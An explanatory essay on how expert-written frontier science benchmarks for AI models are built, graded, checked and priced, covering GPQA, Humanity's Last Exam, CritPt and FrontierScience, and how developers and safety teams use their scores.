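# Expert-written science benchmarks for frontier AI: why they are built and how long they last

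## What a frontier science benchmark is and what its score is used for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A frontier science benchmark uses scientific questions hard enough to test frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. For the best-known ones, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors write questions from their own fields and supply the answers. AI companies, their customers, governments and safety researchers use the scores as evidence of what a model can do.

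### One question, from prompt to score

Every benchmark combines a question, a reference answer, a grader and a set of run settings. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built at the AI developer OpenAI and include a biology question that shows how these parts fit together.

The question describes an experiment on HEK293T cells, a common laboratory line of human cells. A researcher treats the cells with CPT, a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I, and then measures the RNA they make from gene X. The gene's sequence suggests a product 2,300 base pairs long, but the measurement shows one of about 2,000. When the researcher adds a second drug, trichostatin A, most of the product is 2,300 base pairs long, with a faint trace at 2,000. The model has to name the process that mainly drives the gene's alternative splicing, which is the cell's choice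 of which stretches to keep in the finished RNA.

The reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, is "RNA polymerase elongation rate." The first drug slows the enzyme that copies the gene into RNA, the second lets it move faster, and the length of the product changes with the enzyme's speed. A model may include this explanation, but the benchmark grades only the final phrase.

Wang and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-5, as the grader, giving it the attempted answer and the reference answer and asking whether the two were equivalent. A response about how fast the polymerase travels should pass, while one that names histone acetylation, which trichostatin A also changes, should fail. Most of the models ran at "high" reasoning effort, which lets a model produce a lot of intermediate text before it answers, and none could browse the web. Each model made 20 independent attempts.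 If 13 match the reference answer, the model earns 65% on this question, and its benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic benchmark, also uses a model as judge. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, together with the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they told the judge only to check whether the two answers match, not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. Other benchmarks use scripts instead. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics benchmark in which the model puts its final answer into a block of code, and scripts compare it with the expert's number, formula or function. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a similar method for the mathematics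 benchmark FrontierMath, where the model submits a short Python function and gets one point or none. Scripts are more predictable than a judge model, but they need answers that a computer can compare exactly. This affects which subjects a benchmark covers. Wang and colleagues included more physics and chemistry than biology in their short-answer set because those fields more easily yield answers in numbers and expressions.

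Run settings can affect a score as much as the choice of model, so a score published without them is hard to compare with any other. On CritPt's full problems, GPT-5 averaged 5.7% with no tools, 10.6% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. On the short-answer part of FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 rose from 67.5% to 77.1% when it reasoned at greater length.

### Terms for reading a score

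The gene X question is closed-ended, meaning it has one final answer that a grader can check. FrontierScience also contains open-ended research tasks. The grader scores these out of ten against an expert's list of criteria and counts seven or more as a success. Most widely used benchmarks use only closed-ended questions, because they take less work to grade and leave less room for dispute.

If the reference answer to a closed-ended question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Such errors lower the benchmark's ceiling, which is the highest score a model can earn by answering every question correctly. If 8 of 100 reference answers are wrong, the ceiling is 92%, and a model that scores 97% has probably reproduced some of the errors.

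A model can score higher through contamination, which is exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers during training or testing. Developers train models on text from the public web, where the answers to many benchmarks appear. Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In it, the company warns that a model may recall such answers instead of working them out, which inflates the score.

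Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each question several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model solves every question with probability p on each independent attempt. Its expected mean@k is p, however large k is, while its expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 30, a developer could truthfully report either a mean@k of 10% or a pass@k of about 96% for the same model on the same questions.

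A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and developed a formal measure of saturation. They distinguish it from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to separate but score well below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may become informative again when a new kind of model arrives.

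### Why the middle of the scale matters

A question separates two models only if one of them solves it more often than the other. If a weaker model can solve the easiest 50 of 100 questions and a stronger one can solve the easiest 70, their scores differ by 20 points. Both would score 100% on a set of questions that the weaker model can already solve, and 0% on a set that is too hard for the stronger one. To show the difference between these models, a benchmark needs some questions that are too hard for the weaker one but not for the stronger one.

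CritPt shows how little a small difference between scores near zero can mean. On its 70 full problems, with five runs each, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.6% and Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.3%. That is two correct answers against one, out of 350, and luck could easily account for the difference. Zhu and colleagues also split each full problem into easier steps, and there the gap was wider. On these 187 steps the same two models averaged 5.6% and 2.6%, or roughly 52 correct answers against 24 out of 935. Because luck can move scores near zero, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI caution that small changes in that range on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of progress.

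Near the top of the scale, the compression can hide much larger differences between models. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 89.5% and Opus 4.6 scores 91.1% on MMMLU, a multilingual set of general exam questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they score 13.6% and 68.8%. The puzzles test a different skill, so the larger gap can't be used to estimate how much the models differ in exam knowledge. But a reader who saw only the exam scores would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

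The usual general exam for models was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers a broad range of academic subjects. As leading models passed 90% on it, attention moved to harder sets written by experts. GPQA (2023) is a "Google-proof" set of multiple-choice science questions written by PhD-level specialists. FrontierMath (2024) consists of original problems by expert mathematicians; it is not a science benchmark, but its history is unusually well documented. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025, contains 2,500 questions gathered through a worldwide call to academics. CritPt followed in September 2025 with 71 unpublished research problems by more than 50 physicists.

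### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmarks to track their own progress and to present new models. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Buyers use the scores to choose between models, but the scores help little once the leading models are within a point or two of each other. Buyers can also use results from third parties. For example, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs new models on CritPt through a grading server that keeps the answers private.

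The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI present Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for governments discussing AI's risks and development. Developers also use test results for legal compliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, refers to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company tests its models against the risk thresholds in that framework.

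A high score on a frontier science benchmark does not prove that a model can do research. Closed-ended questions define the problem in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that much of science consists of proposing new directions and hypotheses, and that their text-only questions leave out laboratory work.

Safety teams use scores more narrowly, to rule out dangerous abilities. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for models able to help build a new biological weapon needs evidence about whether its latest model has that ability. Testing the whole task would be slow and hazardous, so the team picks an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage. If the model genuinely attempts the easier task and fails, the team can rule out the dangerous ability with little effort. Refusals would spoil the test, so Anthropic runs some of its biology tests on a version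 of the model without the usual safety training. A pass proves much less, because the model may still lack other skills that the dangerous task requires, but it means the team can no longer use the easier task to rule out the ability quickly.

Anthropic met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds concerns models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it now relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tooling. They may well have been right, but a survey of staff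 at the company releasing the model is much harder to verify than a test with a limit fixed beforehand, which another team can repeat and an outsider can check.

The same system card describes tests that can no longer track a capability, as well as tests that can no longer rule one out. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity tests, scoring about 100% on Cybench (pass@30) and 66% on CyberGym (pass@1), and that the company could no longer use them to track progress in this area. Unless CyberGym's highest achievable score is far below 100%, Anthropic is using "saturated" more loosely than Akhtar and colleagues define it.

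A safety test can stop ruling out dangerous abilities long before it saturates. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic treats the experts' average score, 0.221, as the level at which a model's performance becomes notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, well above that level but also well below the maximum. Anthropic therefore applies the safeguards meant for models that can help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It is harder to judge whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic had already called its verdict on this for the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, based partly on other automated tests and partly on the work of specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. Those specialists sometimes disagreed. Two of the chemistry experts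 found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero for usefulness.

A new, harder set of questions can restore some of what a safety team, regulator or buyer has lost, at least for a time. Whoever pays for one needs to know whether experts have to write the questions or cheaper authors would do, and how long the benchmark will stay useful.

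## Choosing who writes the questions

The sponsor of a new benchmark can take questions from existing exams and textbooks, pay non-specialists to write them, generate them with AI models, or commission them from working specialists. Specialists cost by far the most. Whether they are worth the money depends on what flaws the cheaper questions have, and whether specialists could fix those flaws by checking the questions instead of writing them.

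### Exams and textbooks

Exams and textbooks contain thousands of questions with answers already worked out, and many are free. Students gathered MMLU's 15,908 questions on 57 subjects from free online material, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission tests (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). MMLU was a useful test at first. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

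Many errors came with the questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In the virology sample, 57% did. Many of the wrong virology answers belong to simple questions, so the errors probably arose when someone converted the textbook into data. In college chemistry, the conversion sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the reader never sees.

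These errors changed both the scores and the rankings. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology sample, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. GPT-4 fell from near the top to last place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first.

Careful processing can prevent much of this. *UGPhysics* (2025) took its questions from undergraduate exercise books, removed duplicates and rewrote linked problems so that each could stand alone. It also dropped every problem without a definite answer, including estimates, proofs and explanations. This makes grading easier but leaves out estimating and explaining, which are a large part of physics.

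A model may have already seen a public question, however carefully the benchmark has been cleaned. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of MMLU questions, and in 18.1% of those on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In its tests, rewording questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Paid non-specialists

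People without specialist training can cheaply write good questions about material that anyone can read and check. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, paid online workers $1,744 for 1,242 answers to reading questions, or about $1.40 an answer. Writing a question takes longer than answering one, but the pay is still far below a specialist's. The usual weakness is that workers who want to maximise their hourly pay write quickly and reuse the same patterns.

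In science, question writers who aren't specialists face the harder problem of telling good sources from bad ones. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark by the research group M-A-P and the technology company ByteDance, has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level fields. At first the team let students from leading Chinese universities find the source material. Specialists (people who had a PhD or were working towards one) judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the project wasted a significant part of its early funding.

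The team then divided the work differently. Specialists chose the sources and supplied a screenshot of each original question, students turned the questions into multiple-choice form, and models flagged suspicious ones, which specialists reviewed for more than 30 minutes each. Some specialists, too, had trusted exercise websites that claimed to have verified their answers, and the team spent a lot of time and money correcting the errors.

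### AI models

A model can write new questions on almost any topic within minutes, and can replace them when they leak. In Majurski and Matuszek's *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), a typical run with the most expensive model cost about $16, which covered both writing a benchmark and testing models on it. Models are also good at producing variations on existing questions. In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026), Wu and Ismaili had a system rework 13 introductory mechanics questions with new settings and numbers, and rated 89% of the results usable without changes.

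The quality of model-written questions is harder to establish at a higher level. *SPM-Bench* (2026) used a largely automated process to produce PhD-level questions on scanning probe microscopy, which images surfaces with a very fine tip. It had four leading models rate 200 of the questions, reported average ratings between 3.86 and 4.71 out of 5, and called the quality near-expert. Those ratings are weak evidence, because models can misjudge how advanced a question is. When *QuantumBench* (2025) had GPT-5 rate questions on quantum science, the model overestimated both their difficulty and the expertise they required, compared with human specialists. Long descriptions and many equations may have made elementary problems look advanced.

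*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. One model reads a textbook chapter, builds a chain of reasoning steps from it, and then writes a question whose solution follows those steps. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Human experts then solved a random tenth of the questions and found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none in two finance sets.

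Those rates are lower than MMLU's 6.49%, but the subjects and checking methods differed, and Islam and colleagues had only one reviewer per field. Majurski and Matuszek used a simpler method and found 111 of 120 textbook-based questions fully correct, an error rate of 7.5%. The two results suggest that models working from a good textbook make about as many mistakes as people copying questions from the web, or fewer.

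A more distinctive weakness of model-written questions is that they tend to suit the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this on machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. When each model both wrote and graded the test, every model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally did better on benchmarks they had generated.

### Working specialists

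Specialists can write questions based on their own unpublished research, as CritPt's physicists did, and know the answers because they did the work. For FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues recruited two groups of specialists, with 42 olympiad medallists or coaches for the short-answer questions and 45 scientists for the research tasks.

The main drawback is the price. David Rein, who led the development of GPQA, wrote on an NYU blog that it cost about $120,000, not counting his own salary. That is roughly $270 for each of the 448 questions in the main set. Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and writing and checking each question took about two hours. Even with good pay, experts are hard to recruit, because the people with the deepest knowledge usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

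Even at that price, the sponsor gets some wrong or ambiguous questions. Rein estimates that GPQA's experts agreed on 74% of the questions collected before filtering, so up to 26% may have been flawed.

### Whether hard questions need a specialist author

The argument for paying experts this much rests on three requirements. The answers must be hard for a model to look up or recall. Someone must know that the reference answers are right. The questions must also resemble those that scientists need to answer, or a high score will mean little.

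Specialists can write questions that are hard to look up. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that experts scored about 65% on GPQA, while non-experts with web access scored about 34%. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones. Neither result rules out that models could write equally hard questions.

Evidence from 2025 suggested that language models couldn't write questions as difficult as those written by people. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities), to the same specifications that the human writers had followed. They discarded invalid and ambiguous items and gave both versions to five models. On DROP, every model scored higher on the model-written version. GPT-4o, for example, scored 84.8 on it and 61.7 on the human-written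 one. The human writers were mostly crowdworkers, so using specialists might have widened the gap.

A year later, *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result for scientific tasks. Its system writes problems for agents, which are models that can run tools and analyse files. In one task, the agent has to determine the crystal structure of caesium lead bromide from a file of ionic radii and a file of classification rules, and must calculate two ratios before it can apply the rules. After each attempt, a judge model looks for shortcuts and ambiguities, and the system revises the task until it is checkable and hard. Agents scored 22.4 percentage points lower on the generated tasks than on a human-curated benchmark in computational biology, and 25.5 points lower in materials science.

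Newer models probably explain part of the reversal, and the repeated revision surely explains some too. Gill and colleagues refined their prompts to make the questions valid, whereas AutoSciBench also revises for difficulty. But an agent will also fail a task whose reference answer is wrong. Model judges rated the generated tasks higher in quality than the originals, but that is reassuring only if the judges can spot such errors. Specialists would have to work through a sample by hand to tell how much of the added difficulty is real. The system also relied on people, because it learned what a good task looks like from 100 human-curated questions in each field.

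Medical schools have compared expert and model authors more directly, by testing people on both kinds of question. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, 128 students and physicians answered 24 questions written by the model and reviewed by experts, and 24 written by humans, without knowing which were which. They got 67% of the model's questions and 65% of the human-written ones right, and the two sets separated strong from weak examinees about equally well.

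*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* tested 159 students and found that human-written questions were clearly better than AI-written ones at separating strong students from weak ones. The discrimination index, which measures this separation, averaged 0.29 for the human questions and 0.19 for the AI questions. 56% of the AI questions fell below the acceptable minimum of 0.20, compared with 26% of the human ones. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, the AI questions were easier but separated students about as well. Both papers studied student exams, and a question that separates students well may be trivial for every current model.

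No published study appears to have asked specialists and current models to write frontier science questions from the same brief and compared the results. Kim and colleagues come closest, and their work is strong evidence against the claim that only a specialist can write a question that a strong model gets wrong.

### Who can vouch for the answer

Specialists may be more useful as checkers than as authors. *CMPhysBench* (2025) uses condensed matter physics problems from 17 textbooks. Specialist doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers verified the solutions and removed ambiguous questions. Islam and colleagues' reviewers needed about 24 minutes per problem, a fifth of the time GPQA's experts spent writing and checking each question. A sponsor can save even more by having only a sample checked.

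Checking answers takes more work as the questions get harder. A checker can follow a textbook solution line by line, but may have to repeat days of work to confirm a result from someone's unpublished research. Only the person who wrote the question can then vouch for the answer without repeating that work.

Models can now help find errors that human reviewers missed. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), by Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University and others, presents a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across many models. On nine widely used benchmarks, experts found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a similar analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Some of its questions failed to separate strong models from weak ones even though experts had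 reviewed them.

These methods help specialists find questionable answers, but someone still has to decide which answer is right. If every leading model rejects the reference answer, it may be wrong, but SuperGPQA reports that the models had often memorised the same wrong solution from an exercise website. A sponsor who replaced the reference answer with the models' answer in those cases would have added errors to the benchmark.

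Some tasks need no reference answer. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents STEMBench, a set of twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. The model submits a working solution, and a program scores it by the measure that researchers in the field use to compare methods. That score is compared with the scores of two other solutions, one that uses no knowledge of the field and one that is an expert's reproduction of a published method. Nobody has to know the best possible solution, and a model could score higher than the published method.

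This approach is the strongest reply to the claim that an author must know the answer, but it still needs specialists to pick a worthwhile problem, choose the right measure and get the published method to work. It also suits only problems where a computer or an experiment can score a solution at reasonable cost.

### Whether the questions measure the right thing

Rein thinks people worry too much about wrong answers in the answer key and too little about validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers care about. Wrong answers in the key reduce the highest score a model can be expected to reach, but scores below that limit are still informative. If 26% of GPQA's original questions were flawed, differences between models scoring under 74% would still mean much the same as before. If a test measures the wrong skill, differences between models can be misleading at any score.

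He argues that benchmark builders who scrape questions from the internet or generate them with models often make this trade without noticing. Experts readily agree on the answers, so the benchmark looks clean, but it is a much weaker measure of the intended ability. A sponsor who compared sources by error rate alone would prefer the worse benchmark.

Rein bases this judgement on experience rather than measurements, but later studies give it some support. The NLP researchers who reviewed Gill and colleagues' material often preferred the model-written items because they followed the specifications more closely. Those items were also simpler and mostly easier for models to solve. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares questions for systems that search documents before answering. The model-written questions were more specific and technical than those from real users, which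 were often general or even vague. One of Majurski and Matuszek's chemistry questions asks how "the text" describes the protective films on copper and stainless steel. It tests whether a model has read a particular passage rather than whether it has knowledge a chemist needs.

Hiring specialists doesn't guarantee validity either. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few test abilities rigorously. Specialists asked to write questions with short, checkable answers may produce puzzles unlike anything in their work, particularly if the sponsor pays only for questions that current models fail.

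*TheoPhysEval* (2026) asked theoretical physicists for the hardest problems in their current research and didn't remove the ones that AI agents could solve, so that the set would represent the field. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the paper can't rule out leaks.

I find Rein's argument convincing as a warning about shortcuts, but it applies less to newer methods.

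### Whether model-written questions rank models correctly

A buyer who only wants to know which model is better may not care whether the questions resemble research, as long as they rank the models correctly. Several studies suggest that model-written questions can do this. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia articles, and the models' average scores fell in the same order as on the original questions. Within single subjects the agreement was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. Majurski and Matuszek rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks and got a rank correlation of 0.83.

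*SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can spot mismatches between a scientific paper and its code. Results on real and artificial mismatches had a correlation of 0.94, but the researchers still recommend using real ones to measure a model's absolute performance and artificial ones only to compare models.

Gill and colleagues found a case, CondaQA, where models ranked differently on the human-written and generated sets. They counted how often a model answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. Of five models, Llama 3.3 came first on the human-written set and last on the generated one. The sets were small, so chance may have contributed to the difference, but a buyer using the generated set would have rejected the model that did best on the original.

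High correlations are also easier to get when the models differ widely. Majurski and Matuszek's models ranged from very small ones to large commercial ones, and almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. Separating the three or four best models is much harder, and a test that favours its own author could decide their order. Majurski and Matuszek say that their method is not yet suitable for the most capable models.

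### When each source is enough

Who should write the questions depends mainly on how someone could verify the answers. Existing questions are enough if the test covers knowledge that universities teach and the answers are in a reliable textbook, provided that specialists check a sample and the models being compared still score well below the ceiling. Models can write the questions when the sponsor needs wide coverage or has to replace questions often. They should work from sources chosen by a specialist, and no model should be ranked on questions it wrote.

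Non-specialists can write the questions when any careful reader could confirm the answers from the material supplied. In advanced science, they should convert and format questions but leave the choice of sources to specialists. When a program or an experiment can score the solution, specialists should spend their time choosing the problem and the measure used to score it.

Specialists need to write the questions themselves when no source contains the answer and a checker would have to redo the research to confirm it. They are also the safer choice when someone will use the score to claim that a model can do a scientist's work, because a cheaper set of questions may rank models correctly but still be weak evidence for that claim.

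## Commissioning and checking expert questions

Specialists make mistakes that a sponsor from outside their field can't spot, so sponsors usually hire more specialists to check the questions. One specialist writes a question, a second from the same field tries to answer it, and the first revises it. People from other fields then try it with a search engine, and the sponsor keeps the questions that most of them get wrong. GPQA measured how well each group did, which makes it a useful standard for judging later benchmarks.

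### Recruiting and briefing the authors

GPQA paid contractors from biology, chemistry and physics to write its questions. Rein thinks a project also needs people who want to contribute to AI evaluation for its own sake. Some later benchmarks offered academic credit. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, offered co-authorship of its paper to anyone who had a question accepted.

Even an excellent physicist may never have written a question for a computer to grade. Zhu and colleagues gave each CritPt contributor at least an hour's introduction to language models and the benchmark's rules before they began writing. Many physics problems have the answer 0, 1/2 or π, which a model can reach through bad reasoning. The rules therefore required answers that are harder to guess, such as a decimal number to several places, a large integer or a long expression. Where a topic called for a yes-or-no answer,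 contributors asked several related questions, and the model had to get them all right. The chance of guessing four such answers correctly is one in sixteen, compared with one in two for a single question.

### Writing the question

GPQA's questions are short and offer four options, and Rein allows 30 minutes for writing one. CritPt uses larger problems, which typically modify a published result, apply a known method to a new system, or require a calculation that a paper skipped.

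The one CritPt problem published with its solution concerns quantum error detection, in which extra qubits reveal when a computation has gone wrong. Four physical qubits store the state of two logical ones, and every two-qubit gate in the circuit fails with probability p. The model must calculate how close the final state is to the intended one after the experimenter discards every run with a detected error. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p. It is too complicated to guess, and a program can check a model's answer against it.

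Each CritPt author also supplied a solution, often more detailed than a journal article, with derivations, code and references. This adds to the author's work but saves the next specialist from reconstructing the argument.

### Having a second specialist answer

GPQA had two experts from the same field try to answer each question. This is a form of expert validation, in which a second specialist answers or checks a question before the sponsor accepts it. If two people independently reach the same answer, the question probably has one correct answer and gives enough information to find it.

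Across all the questions collected, the experts chose the question author's answer 65% of the time. The team then read the disagreements and found that in a quarter of them the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting these as agreement adds about 9 points and gives Rein's 74% agreement rate.

The 65% reflects both the quality of the questions and the ability of the experts, though people often quote it as the score of a PhD-level scientist. An expert may disagree with a question's author because the question is faulty, because the expert made a mistake, or because two people in the same subfield know different things. A low figure is therefore a reason to read the disagreements, as Rein's team did, before blaming the questions or the experts.

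Agreement can also be misleading, because on a question with four options, an expert who is only guessing picks the author's answer a quarter of the time, even if that answer is wrong. A second expert is worth paying for, since two experts who are both guessing will both pick that answer only one time in sixteen.

### Revising

GPQA allowed each question one revision, after the first expert had answered. An error survived this process in a quantum computing question that asked about the Kraus operators of a quantum state. These operators describe a process that acts on a state, such as noise, so a state has none of its own. The first expert liked the question, accepted the author's answer and put their own down to a careless mistake. The second expert caught the faulty wording and wrote out a correction, but the revision round was over and the error stayed in. One of the formulas was also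 wrong, though a physicist who contacted Rein could still tell which option the author meant.

The expert check worked in this case, but the project left no time to act on the results. A sponsor should keep some of the budget for changes after the last reviewer responds, and have someone recheck any question that changes substantially.

### Testing the question on outsiders

Each GPQA question next went to three skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access, who scored 34%. Laziness can't explain this result, because they spent more than 35 minutes on the average question and stood to earn large bonuses for correct answers. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, says in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that this kind of cross-testing showed that GPQA's chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

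Random guessing would earn 25%. If non-experts guessed blindly whenever they couldn't find the answer, a score of 34% means they found it for only about 12% of the questions (12% plus a quarter of the other 88% is 34%). This is strong evidence that a clever person with a search engine couldn't look up most of the answers in 2023.

Outsiders' scores are weaker evidence of a question's depth. An outsider can fail because the problem requires long reasoning or because the answer depends on an obscure fact. The scores also don't predict how an AI model with a search tool would do, since the model may already know the field.

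Outsiders also fail questions whose reference answers are wrong, so a sponsor who tested only on outsiders would reward those questions as difficult. The gap between the experts' 65% and the outsiders' 34% is more informative than either score, because a faulty question lowers both groups' scores, while a sound, specialised one mainly lowers the outsiders'.

### Accepting questions, and what each one costs

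GPQA exists in three versions. The extended set contains the questions before any filtering. The main set has 448 questions, and the Diamond set, which most developers now report, has 198. A question could enter Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Steel.dev's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page, describes the subset as selected for both difficulty and quality.

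Even this rule lets some errors through, because an expert can pick the author's answer for the wrong reason. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have one objectively correct answer. He suspects the share is near the top of that range but has no measurement to confirm this.

Rein's rough breakdown of the work, at about $100 an hour, gives the cost of each question collected:

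| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Two expert checks, 15 minutes each | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Three non-expert checks, 20 minutes each | 60 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 2 hours | $200 |

Half the money goes on the outsiders. The breakdown probably understates their share, because they spent well over the 20 minutes it allows.

At $200 each, the project's total of about $120,000 would pay for roughly 600 questions. Only 198, about a third of that number, met the Diamond standard, so the project spent about $600 for each Diamond question.

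This makes the acceptance rate as important as the hourly rate. Suppose a sponsor extends each expert check from 15 minutes to an hour. Each question collected would then cost $350, and if a third are still accepted, each accepted question would cost about $1,050. If the longer checks and a proper revision round raise the acceptance rate to half, that cost falls to $700. Rein thinks a project that gives experts much more time could easily cost high six figures or even seven.

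### How three later benchmarks changed the procedure

Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierScience and CritPt all kept specialist authors and specialist reviewers. They differ mainly in how much the reviewers had to do.

| Benchmark | Authors | Specialist check | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Paid contractors | Two experts answer each question | One round |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 contributors to an open call | One to three reviewers grade it against a rubric, then organisers and reviewers approve it | During the first review round |
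| FrontierScience | 42 olympiad medallists or coaches, 45 scientists | At least one reviewer (Olympiad) or two (Research) read the question and solution | Until author and reviewer agree |
| CritPt | More than 50 physicists | Researchers in related areas review it, and other physicists check the derivations | Usually three or more rounds, up to ten |

**Humanity's Last Exam** relied on scale. Its organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. This averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, the same as GPQA's cost per question collected. Most contributors could expect no cash, so co-authorship and the chance of a prize attracted many of them.

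*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The public set contains 2,500 questions, and the organisers also kept a private set. The first filter was therefore a group of AI models, which could test tens of thousands of drafts cheaply but could also let through a question whose reference answer was wrong.

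The human reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, they mainly helped authors write precise questions with definite answers. The organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question. Before release, students from leading American universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions each. The organisers used the first sample to identify common faults, such as answers that depend on rounded numbers, and then removed or revised similar questions. The two samples covered at most 400 of the 2,500 questions, so many may have been released without anyone except the author working through them.

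This was partly unavoidable, because some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments. The organisers wanted such questions because they test knowledge that isn't readily available online. They also asked the public to report errors after release, so part of the checking took place when developers were already quoting scores.

FrontierScience used a smaller group of writers with more visible credentials. The people who wrote its short-answer questions held 108 olympiad medals between them, 45 of them gold. Scientists wrote the longer tasks, which a researcher might meet as part of a larger project and which should take at least three to five hours.

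The scientists also wrote the rubrics, the ten-point lists of criteria used to grade these tasks. One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped molecule used in dyes. The model earns a full point for explaining that the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions, half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail, and nothing for missing them. A rubric can give credit for sound intermediate steps, but its writer must anticipate what a good answer would contain, and a model that takes another valid route may lose points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this grading is less objective than comparing a single number, so they required a second independent review for the research tasks.

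When an author and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Specialists then reviewed the whole collection again and chose 100 of more than 500 olympiad questions and 60 of more than 200 research tasks for publication. The reviewers saw the author's answer and explanation, whereas GPQA's experts had to answer the questions themselves. Reading a solution is much quicker than working one out, but a reviewer can miss an error if the argument is plausible.

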